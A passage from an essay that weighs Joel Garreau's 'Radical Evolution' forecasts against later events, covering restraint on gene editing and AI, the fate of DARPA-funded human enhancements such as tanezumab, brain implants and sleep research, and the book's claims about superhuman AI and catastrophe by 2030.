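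- The world comes to see some enhancement technologies as worth slowing or stopping.
- Researchers stop working on topics they think too dangerous.
- Researchers refuse money for such topics.
- Researchers refuse money from organizations they distrust, such as corporations and the military.

The last is that exponential change in technology has little correlation with the development of society.

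The evidence for a technical slowdown is mixed. Transistor counts still grow, but Garreau's 18-month version of Moore's law now predicts their growth poorly. Some technologies are very late, such as molecule-by-molecule manufacturing, which Joy thought would probably have its breakthrough by 2020. The software sign of a slowdown has not appeared, because AI models keep creating new uses for all the computing power that companies can buy.

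Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to embryos that their descendants would inherit, is the best example of deliberate restraint. Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it. A Chinese court had already jailed the scientist He Jiankui for producing the first gene-edited babies. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organizations called for a ten-year international moratorium. Garreau's model for this sign was the prevention of nuclear weapons' use, which left the weapons in existence. Similarly, research on gene editing in embryos continues where the law allows it. The restraint may not last, because in 2025 a company called Preventive also announced that it had raised $30 million to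 study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

Restraint of AI is much weaker. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). But opponents mostly objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, and a developer who loses in one town can try another. Garreau explicitly did not count protests that only move The Curve from one place to another. Five companies have promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, though some of it is unrelated to the AI build-out, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

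At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). If companies kept to such an agreement, it would be close to what Garreau had in mind. So far it is only a proposal, and he also excluded "mere rhetoric that has little functional outcome". In February, Anthropic, another leading developer, had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

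A few researchers have done what Garreau described. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too. Such departures would have to become much more common to slow the companies down.

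Of the signs, weak links between technology and society have the most support from economic data. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). Steady growth at that rate is also exponential, but output per hour would take 33 years to double, while the transistor count of Nvidia's leading processors has doubled about every 25 months. Some of the technology's effect is lost within programming itself. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

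The 2026 productivity figures cover only a short period, however, and output per hour is a narrow measure of how a society develops. Given Garreau's idea of cultural lag, low productivity growth in 2026 fits a delayed Heaven or Hell as well as it fits Prevail. It would be more useful as evidence if Garreau had said how long a lag he would accept.

A deeper problem with the list is that two or three of its nine signs would appear if chips stopped improving tomorrow because engineers had run out of ideas, even though nobody had chosen that outcome. Garreau does separate choice from other causes earlier in the chapter, when he sorts failed predictions: nuclear fusion proved harder than it sounded, orbital hotels were never profitable, and people turned against new nuclear power plants after bad experience. Only the last of these involved people choosing their future. Choice still mattered to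 him after the book, when he directed a Prevail Project at Arizona State University and asked, in ASU News' *Prevail Project launches global gathering place*, how people could shape their futures "toward our own ends".

The best defense of the list is that a warning sign can be evidence for a scenario without being part of its definition, even if the sign sometimes has other causes. Heaven, and the versions of Hell that depend on a Singularity, need The Curve to continue, so a slowdown makes them less likely and Prevail more likely by comparison. A slowdown also gives people time to deliberate, without which they can hardly choose. Stalled technology is also easier for planners to observe than wisdom.

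That defense works as long as Heaven, Hell and Prevail are the only candidates. Thompson, a professor of religion who thought Garreau too hopeful about human nature, wanted two more chapters, "Flounder" and "Limit". A world in which technology stalled and people coped badly would fit one of those chapters, and a slowdown would be better evidence for such a world than for Prevail.

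## What became of the enhancements expected by 2020

Besides trends and theory, Garreau drew on what he saw in laboratories. Much of this evidence came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon agency that pays universities and companies to attempt very difficult projects. Garreau (2005) writes in *Enhancing the Warriors*, an article for *Fortune*, that DARPA gave him unusual access to its managers and scientists in 2002 and 2003. His reporting is good evidence that people were attempting these projects, much weaker evidence that the projects would succeed, and weaker still that healthy people would buy the results.

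DARPA is also a poor place to look for likely successes, because it favors improbable projects. Garreau wrote that the agency thought somebody else should fund anything that looked like a sure thing, and that not all of its projects would work. Its past successes included the Internet, but a list of famous successes leaves out the failures. Most of its projects had a time frame of five to ten years, so some results should have been visible by 2020.

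### The law student's classmates

In his prologue, Garreau asks readers to imagine a daughter who is now in second grade. Fifteen years later, in about 2020, she comes home for the holidays after her first months at law school and tries to describe her classmates. They think faster than anyone she has met, remember everything and read books in minutes. They are muscular without exercising much, and they go without sleep for a week or more. They share thoughts by "silent messaging", and when they want information they cock their heads and it arrives wirelessly in their skulls. One friend has had a vaccine against pain and can stop a wound from bleeding by concentrating on it.

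These classmates are what Garreau calls the Enhanced. They call the daughter a Natural and look down on The Rest. She is writing a paper on whether a Natural can give informed consent even to a date with one of the Enhanced.

Garreau wrote that the story was "not a prediction". He thought such a world was possible, provided that "some of the engineering currently being funded" succeeded. But the story would require more than "some" of it to succeed, because the classmates have at least eight abilities that nobody had in 2005. If each ability had a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, independently of the others, the most likely number to arrive would be four, and the chance of all eight would be 1 in 256. Scoring the projects one by one is therefore fairer than asking whether such a law school exists.

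The book's marketing omitted the caveat. The publisher's description, quoted in BookBrowse's *Summary and Reviews of Radical Evolution by Joel Garreau*, promised that the enhancements would become part of everyday life "over the next fifteen years". Garreau himself suggested an earlier date in *You're not good enough!*, published in the *Los Angeles Times* in July 2005. He wrote that "in the next few years" your child would come home in tears because other parents had bought their children enhancements and you had not.

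### How the projects turned out

In 2020, healthy people could not buy any of the classmates' abilities in the form Garreau had described. More of these abilities had arrived by late 2026, mostly for patients.

| Enhancement | In 2020 | In late 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | Small trials | First commercial implant, in China | Paralyzed patients |
| Pain vaccine | Awaiting a US decision | Dead since 2021 | None |
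| A week without sleep | No product | No product | None |
| Muscle gene doping | No known case in elite sport | No known case, but a gene therapy for one muscular dystrophy | Patients |
| Exoskeletons | Clinics and some factories | Also light models for hikers | Patients, workers, some healthy buyers |
| Bloodstream robots | Laboratory work | Laboratory work | None |
| Memory pills | No product | No product, but drugs that slow early Alzheimer's disease | Patients |
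| Weight-control drugs | Modest effect | Large effect and strong demand | Patients, some healthy buyers |
| Gene editing | Trials | A treatment for sickle cell disease | Patients |
| Embryo selection | Mostly against inherited disease | Also for predicted traits such as IQ | Parents using IVF |

The pain vaccine nearly arrived on schedule. Rinat Neuroscience, a California company with DARPA funding, was developing it as RI-624, later named tanezumab. The drug was an antibody that soaked up nerve growth factor, a molecule the body needs to transmit the lasting pain of swelling and inflammation. It was not really a vaccine, since it did not train the immune system. A person who touched a hot stove would still feel the first shock and pull away. Garreau reported that the drug blocked intense pain in less than ten seconds and worked for 30 days. Rinat's chief business officer was more cautious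 and told the trade publication BioWorld during the first human trial that the drug was at least five years from the market.

Tanezumab took far longer than that. According to The Antibody Society's *Tanezumab*, human trials began in May 2004, stopped in 2010, and faced restrictions from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) until 2015. The drug then reduced arthritis pain in a large trial, and Pfizer, by then its owner, applied for approval in December 2019. The FDA was due to decide in December 2020, the year in which the law-school story is set.

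In March 2021 the FDA's outside advisers voted 19 to 1 against the companies' plan for managing the drug's risks, the main one being rapid destruction of patients' joints. Many of the experts also noted that the drug worked no better than common painkillers such as Aleve, the Associated Press (2021) reported. Pfizer and its partner Eli Lilly stopped developing it that October, after the FDA declined to approve it and European advisers recommended refusal.

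The regulators were considering tanezumab for people with moderate to severe arthritis, who had a lot to gain. Garreau's article had suggested it for a healthy boy running a marathon, who would have less pain to relieve and would be pounding his joints for hours. Most enhancements face the same difficulty, because healthy people have less reason than sick people to accept a serious side effect, and regulators have less reason to allow it.

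Brain implants have done better, though only for people with severe disabilities. In 2004 Matthew Nagle, a paralyzed man from the Boston area, used an implant made by Cyberkinetics to send an e-mail with his thoughts. The first commercial implant of an approved device that reads signals from inside the skull came 22 years later, on July 13, 2026. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) reported that surgeons in Shanghai gave it to a patient who had lost hand function in a car accident. The system decodes his brain signals to drive an external device that helps his hand move.

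In the United States, Elon Musk's company Neuralink has tested its implant on more than 30 people. In late November 2026, it announced that the FDA had approved a pivotal trial, the kind a company runs to support an application to sell its device. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, whom the journalist Ashlee Vance profiled in *The Merge*, moves a cursor with his mind, much as the monkey Belle played her game.

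These devices carry signals out of the brain, but the law students would also need to receive them. DARPA's researchers hoped to start with marmosets, by sending the brain pattern of one monkey's call into another monkey's brain. Neuralink's first participant with ALS can type a silent message using only brain signals, but the recipient has to read it on a screen. Cochlear implants do carry information inward, and 35,000 deaf people already had them when Garreau was reporting. A healthy person has little reason to have brain surgery for something a phone does well enough.

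The greatest success came from outside the laboratories Garreau visited. DARPA wanted a soldier who could fight for three to five days without food by living off body fat, and the program's manager, Joe Bielitzki, predicted that it would change America's $40 billion weight-loss industry. The industry did change, but because of drugs that imitate gut hormones and reduce appetite. Eli Lilly's *Lilly Reports Robust Third-Quarter 2021 Financial Results* (2021), which recorded the end of tanezumab, also reported that the company had applied to sell one of these drugs, tirzepatide, for diabetes. Three years later, Lilly's chief executive described strong and growing demand for it, according to ABC News' *Eli Lilly's third quarter earnings miss and forecast cut*.

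People on tirzepatide live partly off their fat, as Bielitzki intended, but they do so because they eat less, and they also lose some muscle. The drug would therefore be of little use to a soldier. Doctors prescribe it for obesity and diabetes, but some people with neither condition take it to look better, which makes it the closest thing on the list to a mass-market enhancement.

The sleep projects used the widest range of approaches but achieved the least. Researchers at Wake Forest University tried ampakines, drugs meant to correct chemical imbalances in the tired brain, while a team at the Salk Institute tried an antioxidant from cocoa. Others studied birds that migrate for days without sleeping, and dolphins, which rest one part of the brain at a time. DARPA's most ambitious target was a week without sleep, but the History News Network also reported more modest ones, such as a pilot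 flying for 30 hours. The Department of Defense's *Enhancing Human Performance* treated the need for sleep as an open question: "Does the body need to be rebooted each morning after sleep"? The answer appears to be yes, and healthy people who want to stay awake still rely on caffeine and prescription stimulants, as they did in 2005.

Gene doping seemed almost ready. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had bred hugely muscular mice, and one of the researchers, H. Lee Sweeney, said doing the same to people would be "easy". Garreau suggested that the 2004 Olympics might have been the last without genetically altered athletes. No Olympic athlete is known to have used gene doping since, although some could have escaped detection. Five American companies were also racing to sell memory pills, which some analysts thought could add 200 points to a student's SAT score, but the pills have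 not appeared.

Two of the mechanical projects met practical limits. An exoskeleton at Berkeley let a soldier carry 180 pounds as if it weighed 4.4, but a suit that strong needs a lot of energy, and batteries have improved far more slowly than chips. Alan Rudolph, who managed DARPA's work on brain implants, told Garreau that "our power problems are huge". Garreau also cited a $3.7 billion research law from 2003 that could lead to robots in the bloodstream. The nanotechnology that entered millions of bodies, starting in December 2020, was the tiny fat droplets in some Covid-19 vaccines, which have no moving parts.

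Embryo selection is the clearest case of healthy people paying for enhancement. The biotechnology writer Gregory Stock, one of Garreau's spokesmen for the Heaven scenario, expected genetic enhancement to grow out of existing fertility treatment, and it has begun to. Companies now score embryos for disease risk and, in some cases, predicted intelligence. But *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the best-scoring embryo in a typical batch would be only about 2.5 IQ points above the batch average, which is too small a gain to create the gap Garreau imagined between enhanced law students and unenhanced "Naturals".

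Some of the classmates' abilities are now available through tools outside the body. A law student in 2026 can have an AI model summarize a long judgment in seconds, at little cost. The most powerful mental aid since Garreau's book runs on phones and in data centers, although he thought technology was turning inward. A student can start or stop using it at any time, which is one reason his three classes of people have not formed around it.

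### Bradley's gradual change

In his 2007 review, Bradley expected human nature to change through "an accumulation of nearly imperceptible changes" rather than a shocking revolution, at least from genetic and cell-based technologies. He blamed Garreau's choice of sources for the book's more dramatic picture. Most scientists do what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, working out details within an accepted theory, and Bradley thought these "trench workers" were the people to ask about dates. They knew how much money, time and collaboration even a modest discovery takes, and how long clinical trials and government approval then take.

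He also pointed to the complexity of genes. When researchers switch off a gene with a vital function in a mouse, the mouse often seems perfectly healthy, probably because other genes take over. In other cases, switching off a gene with one known function causes changes that seem unrelated to that function. Bradley concluded that, "with a few exceptions", altering one or a few genes would not be a safe or realistic way to cure disease or improve people in the foreseeable future.

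Bradley was right about the dates. Tanezumab spent 17 years in the process he described, and sickle cell disease, which comes from a single faulty gene, is the kind of exception he allowed for. But half of the items in the table had not arrived by late 2026, which fits his skepticism better than his picture of steady small changes. The weight-loss drugs also fit that picture poorly, since many people noticed their effects within a few years, although decades of routine hormone research came first. The sudden rise of AI does not count against his forecast, because he limited it to biology. He thought genetic enhancement would come eventually, and was content to leave it to distant descendants.

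Garreau did not become more cautious as 2020 approached. *Former journalist who embedded with DARPA delivers 'Radical Evolution' seminar* (Bassett, 2016) describes a seminar he gave at an Army base in Illinois in July 2016. He told the audience that changes in what it means to be human were "coming at you right now, on our watch", much as he had written in 2005 that the innovations were "hitting the market on our watch". He still used Belle as an example, but the fighter that a pilot might fly by thought was now an F-35 instead of an F-22. He also cited the gene-editing method CRISPR as a new way to reduce sleep.

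DARPA's managers also kept moving the date. In about 2015 one of them, Geoffrey Ling, predicted aircraft controlled by thought and minds downloaded to external drives, and said that "the next 20 years are going to make our heads spin", according to Scientific American's *Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons*. A forecast that is always a decade or two away is hard to prove wrong but is little help in planning.

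### The claims that run to 2030

The deadlines for two of the book's claims have not yet passed. In its Singularity Scenario, greater-than-human intelligence arrives "before 2030", as quoted in Bostrom's review in Scientific American. Garreau was describing a scenario, not making his own forecast.

This claim has held up much better than the predicted enhancements. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). AI is also becoming good at AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and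 this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Eight tasks and less than a year of progress are too little evidence to establish that AI will soon improve itself without help. People still set the goals and can still follow the results. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's October proof in quantum physics within weeks. AI now surpasses the best humans at some intellectual work, and there is a serious possibility that it will surpass them at nearly all of it before 2030. Even that would not by itself mean that change had become too fast to comprehend.

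The other claim is that Hell would arrive within "the next 25 years or so", which also means by about 2030. One of Garreau's warning signs was the accelerating destruction of "large chunks of the human race or the biosphere". Nothing on that scale has happened to humanity. The Covid-19 pandemic killed well under 1 percent of the world's people, and scientists still disagree about whether it began in a laboratory.

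How reassuring that is depends on whether the danger follows The Curve. By the end of 2026, about 21.5 of the 25 years had passed. If the danger were the same every year, 86 percent of it would be over. But if it grew with the power of technology, doubling every 18 months, about 80 percent of it would fall in the remaining three and a half years.
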